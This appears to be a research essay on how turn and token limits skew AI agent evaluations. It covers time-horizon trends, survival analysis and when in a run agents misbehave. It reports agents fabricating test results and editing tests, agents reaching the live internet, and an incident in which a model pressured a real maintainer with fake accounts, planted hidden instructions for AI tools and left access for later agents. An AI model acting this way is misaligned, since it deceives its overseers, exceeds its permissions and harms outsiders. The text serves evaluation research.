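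In July, AISI compared models' time horizons under token limits of 2.5 million and 50 million. With the larger limit, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours, and that of the most capable models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The trend fitted to leading models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger limit.

The larger budget lengthened the horizons. It also made the trend steeper, because newer models gained more from it. If the small budget had cut every model's horizon to a seventh, all the points on the chart would have been lower by the same distance and the slope would have been unchanged.

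If horizons at 2.5 million tokens doubled every 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would double them every 2.9 months. They would then grow 17-fold in a year instead of sixfold. If the larger budget multiplies the newest models' horizons by seven, it would multiply those of models from a year earlier by only about 2.4.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. In May, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so 14 hours is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer tasks. AISI also could not calculate horizons without the cap then, because fitting a logistic curve requires enough failures to locate where success drops off, and the newest models failed too rarely.

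AISI's July estimates come from a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values of the curve's parameters. The penalty gives a finite horizon where an ordinary fit might not, but its strength then affects the estimate. This effect probably matters most for the newest models at the largest budget, whose estimates also make the trend steeper.

In the worked example, losing every success on the longest tasks shortened the 80% horizon by about a third if the slope stayed fixed, and slightly lengthened it if the slope was refitted. Such losses alone can't easily explain the sevenfold change in AISI's data. This suggests that the smaller budget also removed many successes on tasks of a few hours, or that the curves at the two budgets have quite different slopes.

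### METR's trend

Kwa and colleagues' original study found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and switched to different evaluation software. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes the changed estimates mainly to the new set of tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to the software. These changes made the slope of the trend 26% steeper, while AISI's change of budget affected the slope of its own trend by more than twice as much.

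In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR had considered time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its old tasks. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

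In its general procedure, METR aims for a limit that rarely affects the result, whereas AISI knowingly keeps a limit that does affect it. METR gives each of its six runs per task a token limit and a time limit, and afterward checks whether the model's token budget was large enough. METR's description of the procedure doesn't give the size of the limits or define "large enough", so outsiders can't judge how much the limits still lower the newest models' results.

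METR would have to keep raising its limits for this to work. At the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January, horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. If the number of tokens needed grows with human task time as AISI found, tasks at the new horizon would need four to seven times as many tokens. Newer models often need fewer tokens for the same task, which offsets some of this. But a limit that was generous one year could still cut off many successes the next, and progress would then appear to slow because the limit hadn't been raised.

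Limits may matter less for METR's open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. An agent can't easily test whether such a design is good, so extra tokens would probably help less.

The same proportional change in time horizon can also reflect different changes in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's 228 tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For a weak model whose horizon is in the 2-to-30-minute range, a limit that lowers the success rate by only a few percentage points could make the horizon several times shorter.

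### People who fail or give up

Censoring also affects the human times used to calculate time horizons. Kwa and colleagues had about 460 human attempts at tasks in HCAST, the largest of the three task sets in their study, and kept 286 successful ones. The rest had failed or had problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. A person who gives up after eight hours would have needed more than eight hours to finish the task, so discarding the attempt makes the task look shorter than it is.

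Suppose two people finish a task in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and a third gives up after 8 hours. The geometric mean of the two finishing times is √(2 × 4.5), or 3 hours. The third person would have needed at least 8 hours, so the mean for all three would be at least the cube root of 2 × 4.5 × 8, or about 4.2 hours. An agent that solves the task therefore deserves credit for a task of at least 4.2 hours instead of 3.

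The right figure is harder to determine. The Kaplan-Meier estimator would be biased because people mostly give up when they are stuck, so those who stopped are not comparable with those still working at the same point. Some of those who stopped might never have succeeded. Kwa and colleagues also paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than others, which gave anyone who had fallen behind less reason to continue.

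*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on 29 November, estimated that taking failed human attempts into account raises models' horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Human times are also uncertain for other reasons. An error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

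The trend is much steadier than the horizons because the logistic formula depends only on the ratio *t*/*h*. If every task takes people 40% longer than METR assumed, every model's horizon is also 40% longer, but the doubling time stays the same. The trend changes only if the correction is larger for long tasks than for short ones.

METR may have assigned stronger programmers to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data from METR. In that case, the recorded times would understate the length of hard tasks in particular. Newer models' true horizons would be longer than METR reports, while older models' horizons would change little, so horizons would be growing faster than reported. Few tasks as long as newer models' horizons have measured times. In the January version of METR's suite, only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more had them, and the rest relied on estimates.

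A horizon's definition can also account for human failures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* fits one logistic curve to people's success rates and another to each model's, and defines the horizon as the task length at which the curves cross. This is the longest task on which the model is at least as reliable as a person. The horizon defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

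Such a large difference doesn't require faster progress. If the slopes are *βₐ* for the agent and *βₚ* for people, and both stay constant, the logarithm of the crossing point grows

*βₐ* / (*βₐ* − *βₚ*)

times as fast as the logarithm of the agent's 50% horizon. A human slope 72% as steep as the agent's would be enough to turn 6.8 months into 1.9. When the slopes are similar, the denominator is small, and a minor error in either one changes the result a great deal. The human curve also depends on how long people were willing to try. With more patience or better pay, some of the failures would have become successes, just as some of an agent's would with a larger budget.

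### Failure per minute of human time

Survival analysis appears in this debate in another form, which is easy to confuse with the analysis of cut-off runs. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. Its success rate then halves with every additional *h* of task length, like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

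probability of success = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

An agent with a half-life of one hour solves half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues' estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet give about 25%, which is fairly close given how uncertain the estimates are.

Gus Hamilton replied by fitting a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with task length. The fitted hazard fell with task length for every model. The shape parameter *k* was about 0.6 for many of them, and a value of 1 would mean a constant hazard. Ord now thinks Hamilton is probably right. If *k* is 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon solves 35% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, which is more than the half-life model predicts. It solves 63% of half-hour tasks, which is less than the 71% that the half-life model predicts.

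For people, *k* was about 0.4, so their success rate declines more slowly as tasks get longer. This is consistent with the flatter human slope that could explain why the crossing point grows fast.

The data don't establish which curve is right. The Weibull and METR's logistic fit about equally well near the 50% horizon, but the Weibull's 99% horizon is only about a twentieth as long as the logistic's. The hazard can fall even if agents don't become more reliable as they work, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. If the hazard were constant within every task, the successes on long tasks would still come mostly from the easier kind, so the hazard averaged over all tasks would fall.

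Both models define the hazard over human task length, not the agent's turns. Each run provides only the length of its task and whether the agent succeeded, so nobody observes an agent failing at "minute 40" of a task. A 40-minute task may take the agent ten turns or a hundred. An evaluator therefore can't use a *k* below 1 to judge whether a run that has reached turn 64 is worth continuing. In Gao and Peng's baseline, which is evidence on that question, the success rate fell as runs got longer.

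A turn or token limit can still distort these curves. When evaluators score stopped runs as zero, they add failures that are concentrated on the longest tasks. These failures make the hazard appear to rise with task length, which raises the estimate of *k*. This could explain some of the gap between agents and people if METR's limits stopped many runs that would have succeeded.

### Rankings under a shared limit

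When newer models gain more from a large budget, a small one makes them look more alike. In *CyberGym-E2E*, the test of finding and repairing security flaws, Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.4 percentage points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro after 30 minutes and 11.5 points ahead after 90. (Opus 4.5 had no spending limit in those runs, which accounts for some of its lead.)

A short limit can also reverse the ranking of two models. In the same test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was slightly ahead of GPT-5.2-Codex after 30 minutes, when Sonnet had almost finished improving and GPT-5.2-Codex had barely started. An hour later, Sonnet had completed only about half as many tasks as GPT-5.2-Codex.

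How models rank depends on the tasks as well as the budget. AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, even though they do better overall. A benchmark with many such tasks could put an older model ahead at any budget.

Percentile cut-offs are a poor basis for comparing models when the evaluator calculates them separately for each model, because a model that takes more turns gets a higher limit. In Gao and Peng's experiment, the 75th percentile was about 64 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet and 44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their counts for unlimited runs and silent limits show how much this affects the comparison.

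| Limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| none | 75 solved | 63 solved |
| each model's own 75th percentile | 63 solved | 54 solved |
| 44 turns for both | 24 solved | 54 solved |

Claude is nine tasks ahead when the agents have separate turn limits, but 30 behind when both are limited to 44 turns, because only 27 of its 100 runs had finished by that point. The agents' work is the same in the last two rows, since all the figures come from the same recorded runs.

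A shared turn limit can be unfair to models that do less per turn. If one model does in a single turn what another spreads over three, it will look better under a tight limit even if both use the same number of tokens. Someone choosing between models usually cares more about money. Gao and Peng's results with the countdown allow a rough cost comparison, at the prices they paid without caching. Claude solved 63 of 100 tasks for $384 with its limit at the median, Gemini solved 63 for $408 with no limit, and GPT 4.1 solved 62 for $322 with no limit. Claude's 12-task lead when every model runs to the end therefore largely disappears when the models spend similar amounts.

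## Whether risky behaviour comes late in a run

A turn limit can hide misconduct as well as success. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent will delete files that it should leave alone. If the evaluator stops a run at turn 64 and the agent hasn't deleted any of them, the run is right-censored, just like a run stopped before the agent solved its task. Scoring the run as well behaved can make the agent look safer than it is, which is usually a worse mistake than making an agent look less capable by scoring an unfinished run as a failure.

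How much risky behaviour a turn limit hides depends on when in a run agents misbehave. Evidence on when agents fail is only a partial guide to this, because an agent can fail without misbehaving, for example by misreading a bug and submitting a wrong patch. It can also do something its user would forbid, such as editing the tests to make its patch pass, inventing a test result or attacking a computer unconnected with its task, and it may even solve the task that way.

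### Reasons to expect trouble late

An agent has more reason to cheat after its honest attempts fail. If it can't make a test pass, it may edit the test, or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. Since the longest runs tend to succeed least often, a turn limit set at a percentile of run length cuts short the runs in which an agent is most likely to be stuck.

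In a long run, a rule the user stated at the start may also be lost when the software summarises the history. A summary can also preserve a mistake and pass it on to the agent that continues from it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a hacking test in which an agent attacked real people, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. When they applied the usual summarising step to the record of that run, the summary called those people "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

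An agent may also gain access as it works, adding passwords, accounts and running programs to whatever its evaluator provided at the start. In its first few turns, it can't carry out an action that depends on all of these.

Some misconduct appears only at the end of a run, such as a final report claiming that all tests pass when the agent never ran them. If the evaluator stops the run without warning, the agent never writes that report, so the evaluator can't find out whether the report would have been honest.

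The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic carried out before letting its staff use the model widely as an agent. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only during later internal use, and that long runs on networked systems were hard to test in a short period. This is consistent with risky behaviour coming late in a run, but wider use also means more runs, which would reveal rare misconduct even if it always happened in the first ten turns.

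### Reasons to expect it early or evenly

An agent often has the opportunity for risky behaviour from the start of a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the agents to the open internet. An agent in that position may reach an outside system as soon as it starts exploring, without needing to collect anything first.

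Evaluators can also deliberately create an early opportunity for risky behaviour. To test whether an agent will read a file marked as private, they can put the file in the first folder the agent opens, so that they don't have to run the agent for a hundred turns first. Violations in such a test come early because of its design, so their timing is weak evidence of when violations happen in ordinary work.

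An announced turn limit may encourage shortcuts, and so cause misconduct as well as hide it. Most of the extra patches that Claude 4 Sonnet submitted under Gao and Peng's countdown were wrong. A wrong patch is an ordinary failure, but an agent that submits unfinished work to meet a deadline may also exaggerate how well it has tested that work.

Finally, the hazard of misconduct may be constant. More violations would then occur in early turns than in late ones, because fewer runs reach the late turns. To find out whether agents become riskier as they work, an evaluator has to compare hazards rather than counts of violations.

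### When ordinary failures begin

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench tasks by seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, each working with three kinds of agent software. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for every run, and two people then read the whole record and settled the labels. The labels mark three points in each run: the decisive error that led to the failure, the point after which the agent never got back on course, and the first visible sign that something was wrong.

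The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, where a step is one turn. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no recovery around step 12, and the first visible sign, in runs that had one, around step 16. In one example, an agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2, failed without getting an error message, and built a whole website in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when the version-control program found no project there.

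These figures may make failure look earlier than it is. People who know how a run ended can blame an early mistake that the agent might still have corrected. Zhao and colleagues also left out 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally or never finished. They attribute most of these to infrastructure and agent software, but if long runs broke down more often than short ones, late errors would be under-represented.

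*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) relies less on hindsight. It locates the decisive step by continuing a failed run from different points and measuring how often the continuations succeed. It also includes stopped runs, with 18 of its 47 having reached the step limit. The runs were 40 to 100 steps long, and the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through. This is close to the 26% in Zhao and colleagues' sample (step 7 of 27), although the two studies used different tasks and methods.

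So a limit that covers the first third of a typical failed run will usually include the mistake that ruined it, but may cut off the consequences. In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, only 18% of the agents gave up soon after the point of no recovery. Another 24% spent most of the remaining run trying to fix the wrong problem, for a median of 21 more steps. An early mistake can therefore leave the agent stuck for many steps, which is when the first argument for late misconduct applies.

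### Long series of requests

Two benchmarks follow agents through a series of requests on the same project. *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build a web server and then make up to 100 changes to it. Each request could take an agent many turns. A session ended the first time the agent couldn't pass the tests for a request.

Without feedback from the tests, the best combination of model and software was GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, with Mini-SWE. It got through an average of 6.2 stages, counting the initial build. With detailed test results, two retries per request and different software, OpenCode, the same model averaged 57.0 stages. A benchmark of five requests would have missed most of the difference between good and poor combinations.

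The averages don't show whether agents become less reliable as a session goes on. The program grows to as many as 6,000 lines during the session, so later requests may be harder even if the agent is working as well as before. Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents pay less attention to their instructions as the history grows, since in many failures the agent broke rules in a file it could reread at any time. They did not test this explanation separately.

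One kind of failure in these sessions comes close to risky behaviour. Agents were told to stop a running program only by its ID number, but some stopped every program that matched a loose pattern, including the software that was running the agents themselves. This ended 11 of 20 sessions in the worst combination. On a company's server, the same command could shut down programs that other people depend on.

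Such failures and other infrastructure problems became more prominent when agents had ten retries per request, because the retries let them fix many of their coding mistakes. With fewer retries, a coding mistake is more likely to end the session before these problems arise. An ordinary failure can therefore be a competing event for a violation, and a better coder may commit more violations simply because its sessions last longer.

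*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) uses chains of 20 coding requests. Among 1,645 chains with a new failure, it measured how often the first such failure broke something that had worked before. This share rose from 37.8% when the first failure came in requests 1 to 5 to 49.6% in requests 6 to 10 and 51.5% in requests 11 to 15, then fell to 38.3% in requests 16 to 20. These percentages are shares of first failures, so they don't measure whether failures became more frequent later in a chain.

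### Invented evidence of success

Zhao and colleagues also measured when one risky behaviour, fabricating evidence, begins. In 26% of the failed runs (about 308), the agent claimed success and backed the claim with fake evidence, which is worse than submitting a wrong patch in the belief that it works. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery, and the median start was exactly at that point. They conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not its cause.

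That supports the argument about stuck agents, but a typical turn limit wouldn't necessarily hide the behaviour. The median point of no recovery was around step 12. If the runs with fabrication were similar to the other failed runs, most of the fabrication began well within a limit of 64 turns. A limit of 10 turns would hide much more. On tasks where agents work for several hundred turns before they get stuck, a 64-turn limit could also hide most of the fabrication.

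After the point of no recovery, runs in which the agent mainly fabricated lasted a median of only 8 more steps. A silent turn limit that falls within those steps could keep the false claim out of the record, even if the mistake behind it is plainly visible there.

Zhao and colleagues report the timing of only one violation, fabrication, and mainly in relation to the failure. Neither they, nor Sobal and colleagues, nor Järviniemi and colleagues report the turn at which each violation occurs in coding runs without a turn limit. An evaluator would need that data to calculate how much misconduct a given cut-off hides.

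### AISI's July 2026 incident

The most serious example of misconduct in a long run comes from AISI's hacking tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks, with open internet access and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the rate for its own model as 9 of 43 runs.

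In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to its task, found an unrelated open-source project and decided it was part of the exercise. It proposed a malicious change to the code and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Willison (2026) describes a 34.5-hour timeline of this run from AISI's technical report. The timeline marks when the agent opened the malicious change and when an outsider warned about it. Neither Willison nor Järviniemi and colleagues give the hour or the turn, but the latter's summary of the record just before the change shows that the agent had already taken several other steps. It had set up a third GitHub account after the site suspended its first two. It had also posted a false bug report with hidden instructions for AI coding tools and was watching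 for a response.

An evaluator who had stopped this run just before the malicious change would have missed the worst action but could still have seen clear warning signs. An evaluator who had stopped it much earlier might have seen only an agent struggling with a hard task.

AISI's explanation partly supports the idea that stuck agents take more risks. The task was hard, and in several runs an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking solutions. But agents also went beyond the task in some runs where they had everything they needed, so they didn't have to be stuck to do so.

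The incident also shows that access can outlast a run. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, explaining how to use accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. A turn limit on each run doesn't prevent access from accumulating across runs, so a violation at turn 5 of one run may depend on a hundred turns of preparation in another.

### Changes during the attack

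Mythos 5 seems to have kept pursuing its goal while its judgement about what the exercise allowed became less reliable. This differs from what researchers call goal drift, in which an agent gradually moves away from its assigned goal over a long run.

Järviniemi and colleagues studied this by replaying the worst run from just before the malicious change. They edited the summary of earlier work and let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the results of its actions. In the most heavily edited version, 16 changes made it clear that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model continued the attack in all 25 replays of this version.

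They also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model more often answered that the maintainer was part of the simulation and gave more invalid reasons for thinking so, although it had learned nothing to justify the change. Claude Opus 5 reviewed the results of the agent's actions in the 25 replays. It judged that they were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, evidence for a link in one, and neither in six.

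This is direct evidence of a change within a run. An evaluator who questioned the model early would have received better answers than one who waited. But the model attacked in every replay, so the experiment can't show that its worsening answers made an attack more likely.

Another version of the summary kept the other 16 changes and added an explicit instruction not to attack. With this version, Mythos 5 continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays instead of all 25. It is worrying that the model attacked at all, but the difference shows that preserving a single rule in a summary can greatly change its behaviour.

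### Starting an agent late in its work

An evaluator who wants to study late conduct doesn't have to pay for all the early turns. Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, beginning each run with a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The agents were thus already in difficulty at their first turn. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six models did so in 8% or fewer. (GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated.)

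These percentages apply only to agents that have reached such a situation. If violations happen nowhere else,

share of runs with a violation = share that reach the situation × share of those that then commit one

If one in ten ordinary test runs reached a similar point and 60% of those led to an attack, the overall rate would be 6%. Starting runs at a late point is an efficient way to measure how often they go on to an attack, but measuring how often runs reach that point still requires starting them from the beginning and letting them continue long enough.

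Even these runs were too short for Claude Opus 4.8, which reasoned at such length that 153 of its 200 runs filled the million-token context window before reaching the turn limit. It created a fake identity in 27% of runs but tried to deliver malicious code in only 8%. Järviniemi and colleagues think these rates could have been higher in longer tests with summarising switched on.

The models' reasoning hints at what might have happened if the unfinished runs had continued. When Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, such as not being able to open an account. The other five models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. More turns may help an agent get past an obstacle, but an agent that has decided an attack is wrong has less reason to return to it.

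For Opus 4.8, the worst-case lower bound on the share of runs with an attempted delivery is 8%, and the upper bound is between 77% and 85%, depending on how many of the stopped runs had already made an attempt. The true share is unlikely to be near the upper bound, but the bounds alone don't rule out that Opus 4.8 would attack as often as Mythos 5 if it had the same number of turns.

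## Estimating risk from runs that were cut short

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at every turn, whatever it has done before. The share of runs with at least one violation by turn *n* is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

which is 4.9% after 50 turns and 18.1% after 200. An evaluator who stops every run at turn 50 will find the agent almost four times safer than one who stops at turn 200, although both have tested the same agent.

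The effect also appears in real tests, though less strongly. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) puts agents through 180 scenarios in which an automated attacker tries to make them misbehave. The share of unsafe runs was 43.3% with a limit of four exchanges per scenario and 49.4% with a limit of ten, a difference of eleven scenarios. The largest rise, from 62.9% to 80.0%, came in scenarios that test whether mistakes build up over many steps.

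If the hazard had been constant, the cumulative failure rate would have risen from 43.3% after four exchanges to 76% after ten. The actual rise was smaller, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. The agents fail quickly in scenarios they handle badly, so the scenarios still safe after four exchanges are mostly ones they handle well.

### Violations per turn

The simplest correction for run length is to divide by exposure, the total number of turns observed across all runs:

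rate per turn = (runs with a violation) / (turns before each run's first violation or end, including the turn of the violation)

In 1,000 runs of the agent above, a limit of 50 turns would produce about 49 first violations in 48,800 turns, and a limit of 200 would produce about 181 in 181,400 turns. Both give a rate of 0.001 per turn. These totals exclude turns after a run's first violation, because the run can no longer have a first violation. Later violations are worth recording separately, but ten violations of the same rule in a row aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

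A single rate fully describes the agent only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises or falls during a run, the rate again depends on where the evaluator stops. Calculating the rate separately for turns 1 to 50, 51 to 100 and so on would reveal such a change. Evaluators have no good reason to assume a constant hazard by default. Ord dropped that assumption for agents' failures on tasks in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and misconduct may follow yet another pattern.

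### Finishing the task as a competing event

An agent that finishes its task and stops can't break a rule later in the run. Finishing is therefore a competing event for a violation, just as a wrong submission is for a solution. Any estimate of the cumulative incidence of violations, the share of runs with a first violation by a given turn, must account for runs that end this way.

Let *v* be the chance of a violation at each turn and *f* the chance that the agent finishes without one. If both are constant, the cumulative incidence by turn *t* is

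*v*/(*v* + *f*) × (1 − (1 − *v* − *f*)^*t*)

The table uses *v* = 0.001 and compares an agent that never finishes with one that has a 2% chance of finishing at each turn.

| Turn limit | Never finishes | 2% chance of finishing per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 4.7% |
| none | 100% | 4.8% |

A Kaplan-Meier estimate that treats finished runs as censored would give the figures in the middle column for both agents, as if their tasks never ended. Those figures are useful for someone who plans to give an agent much longer tasks, provided the hazard stays the same on those tasks.

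The rate and the cumulative incidence can rank two agents in opposite orders. A faster agent with *v* = 0.002 and *f* = 0.08 breaks rules at twice the slower agent's rate per turn, but does so in 2.4% of its tasks, half the slower agent's share. The faster agent is the better choice for someone with a fixed list of tasks, but it will produce more violations for someone who keeps an agent running all day and gives it a new task whenever it finishes one.

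Rufibach, Beyersmann and colleagues (2024), in *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, measured how much the choice of method affects estimates of side-effect risk in drug trials. They compared estimates for 186 types of side effect in 17 trials, using the Aalen-Johansen estimator as the standard. Kaplan-Meier estimates were about 1.2 times the standard on average and up to five times as high. The simple share of patients with the side effect was usually close to the standard, but could be as low as a third of it because doctors had followed some patients for less time than others. These errors did not cancel when the researchers compared two treatments. Assuming a constant hazard added little error as long as the calculation included competing events.

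For agents with a shared silent limit, the simple share is too low only when some runs crash early or fill their context windows.

In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs by Claude Sonnet on simulated office and technical tasks, and sorted every step into five levels from safe to violated. They then estimated the chance of moving from one level to another at each step. Their model has no level for a completed task, and an agent can't leave the violated level, so the model predicts that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised.

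Violations occurred in 2 of 67 code-debugging runs, 4 of 90 system administration runs, 80 of 100 data-handling runs and all 100 runs that involved research and communication. The recorded runs averaged 8.3 steps. The figure for research and communication may be too high, because the labels depended mostly on which tool an agent used and couldn't show whether it had removed private details from an email before sending it. Dhodapkar and Pishori use the model mainly to predict violations within the next few steps, where it matters less that the model ignores the chance of a run finishing. Because the rates differ so much between kinds of task, an average over all four would not describe any of them accurately.

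### When no run contains a violation

Safety tests often find no violations. Suppose an evaluator observes none in 100 runs totalling 5,000 turns. The estimated hazard is zero, but the true hazard may be higher. If the hazard is *h* at every turn, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *h*)^5000. This chance falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/5,000, or 0.0006, so the evaluator can be 95% confident that the hazard is no higher than that.

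When more than 30 observations include no events, the upper 95% limit on the risk is 3 divided by the number of observations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations.

A hazard of 0.0006 sounds low, but over a 500-turn run it gives

1 − (1 − 0.0006)^500 = 26%

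if the agent works for the whole 500 turns. The clean record is thus compatible with a violation in one long run out of four. To bring the upper limit for such a run down to 1%, the evaluator would need about 150,000 clean turns, which means 3,000 runs of 50 turns or 300 runs of 500.

At a hazard of 0.0006 per turn, ten million turns of use would contain about 6,000 violations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses the same problem of scale for single queries, which are far more numerous after release than in testing. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a particular bad output, even when that output never appears. It uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast the highest ones among queries in real use. This gets more information from a small test than counting failures does, but the test queries must still resemble real ones.

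The 26% figure also holds only if the risk per turn is no higher at turn 400 than at turn 40. Clean runs that all stop at turn 50 place no limit on a risk that begins at turn 51. An agent with no chance of a violation in its first 50 turns and a 1% chance at each later turn would pass any number of such tests, yet break a rule in 99% of 500-turn runs. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) gives a small real example, in which none of the 16 unsafe runs failed in the first four turns and it took until turn 11 for half of them to fail.

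How much a clean record shows also depends on how well violations are detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers who find no side effects to consider how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients were followed and for how long. If a monitor catches only half of an agent's violations, the upper limit on the hazard doubles to 0.0012, and the upper limit on the risk for a 500-turn run rises from 26% to 45%.

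### Turns from the same run are not independent

The 5,000 turns come from only 100 runs. If just a few tasks lead the agent to break a rule, the turns within a run tend to be safe or unsafe together. If 3% of tasks made the agent break a rule at its first turn and the others never did, an evaluator who tested it on 100 randomly chosen tasks would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no violations. The hazard at the first turn could therefore be as high as 3%, fifty times the limit calculated from 5,000 turns.

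The same data support a safer statement that doesn't depend on how the turns are related. If all 100 runs lasted 50 turns, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most 3% of similar runs contain a violation within 50 turns. This treats each run as one observation and assumes the runs are independent, which is doubtful if an agent can leave messages or accounts for later runs, as one did in AISI's July incident.

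Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove a result about risk over many turns that doesn't require independence. If the chance of a violation at each opportunity is at least *ε*, whatever has happened so far, then the chance of at least one violation in *n* opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − *ε*)^*n*

This tends towards certainty as *n* grows. A hazard that is always above zero doesn't guarantee that, because it can shrink too fast. For example, if the hazard is 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the total risk approaches but never exceeds 50%.

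Safety evaluators usually need an upper limit, and the formula provides one if the hazard cannot exceed *ε* after any history. A limit on the average hazard isn't enough. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a hidden cause that affects an agent's whole attempt at a dangerous task. Suppose the task has two stages, and the agent gets through both in the 10% of attempts where the cause is present and neither in the rest. Testing each stage from a fresh start would show a 10% success rate. Multiplying the two rates gives 1% for the whole task, but the true figure is 10%. An agent's mistaken belief that it is in a simulation could have this effect, because the belief might carry over from one step to the next.

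Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that the risk estimated from a test with no successes depends heavily on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. They reanalyse a published test in which Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten attempts at each of four stages. They assume that the stage tests represent real use, and they count each try at a stage as one attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, they can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1% for 185 further attempts. If the agent keeps every stage it has completed, the same bound holds for only 10.

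Coding agents are often closer to the second case. Files, passwords and accounts usually remain after a failed step, so a clean record in short tests may be weak evidence about the risk in a long campaign.

### Survival analysis of language models

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies these methods to a version of the Stanford marshmallow test, which poses a much simpler choice than whether to break a rule. The agent can claim one marshmallow at any of 20 steps, which ends the episode, or wait until the end for two. The study covers 84,540 episodes with eight models, most of them small or older. Claiming is the only event that can end an episode early, so no competing events can bias the Kaplan-Meier estimate.

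Agents claimed early in 17.6% of episodes, and in 6.2% they did so at the first step. If the hazard had stayed at its first-step level, agents would have claimed in 72% of episodes by the end. The average combines three patterns. Some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, had a low and nearly constant hazard. Others, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, claimed mainly in the first few steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and another rise in the last six steps. Runs limited to ten steps would not have shown that later rise.

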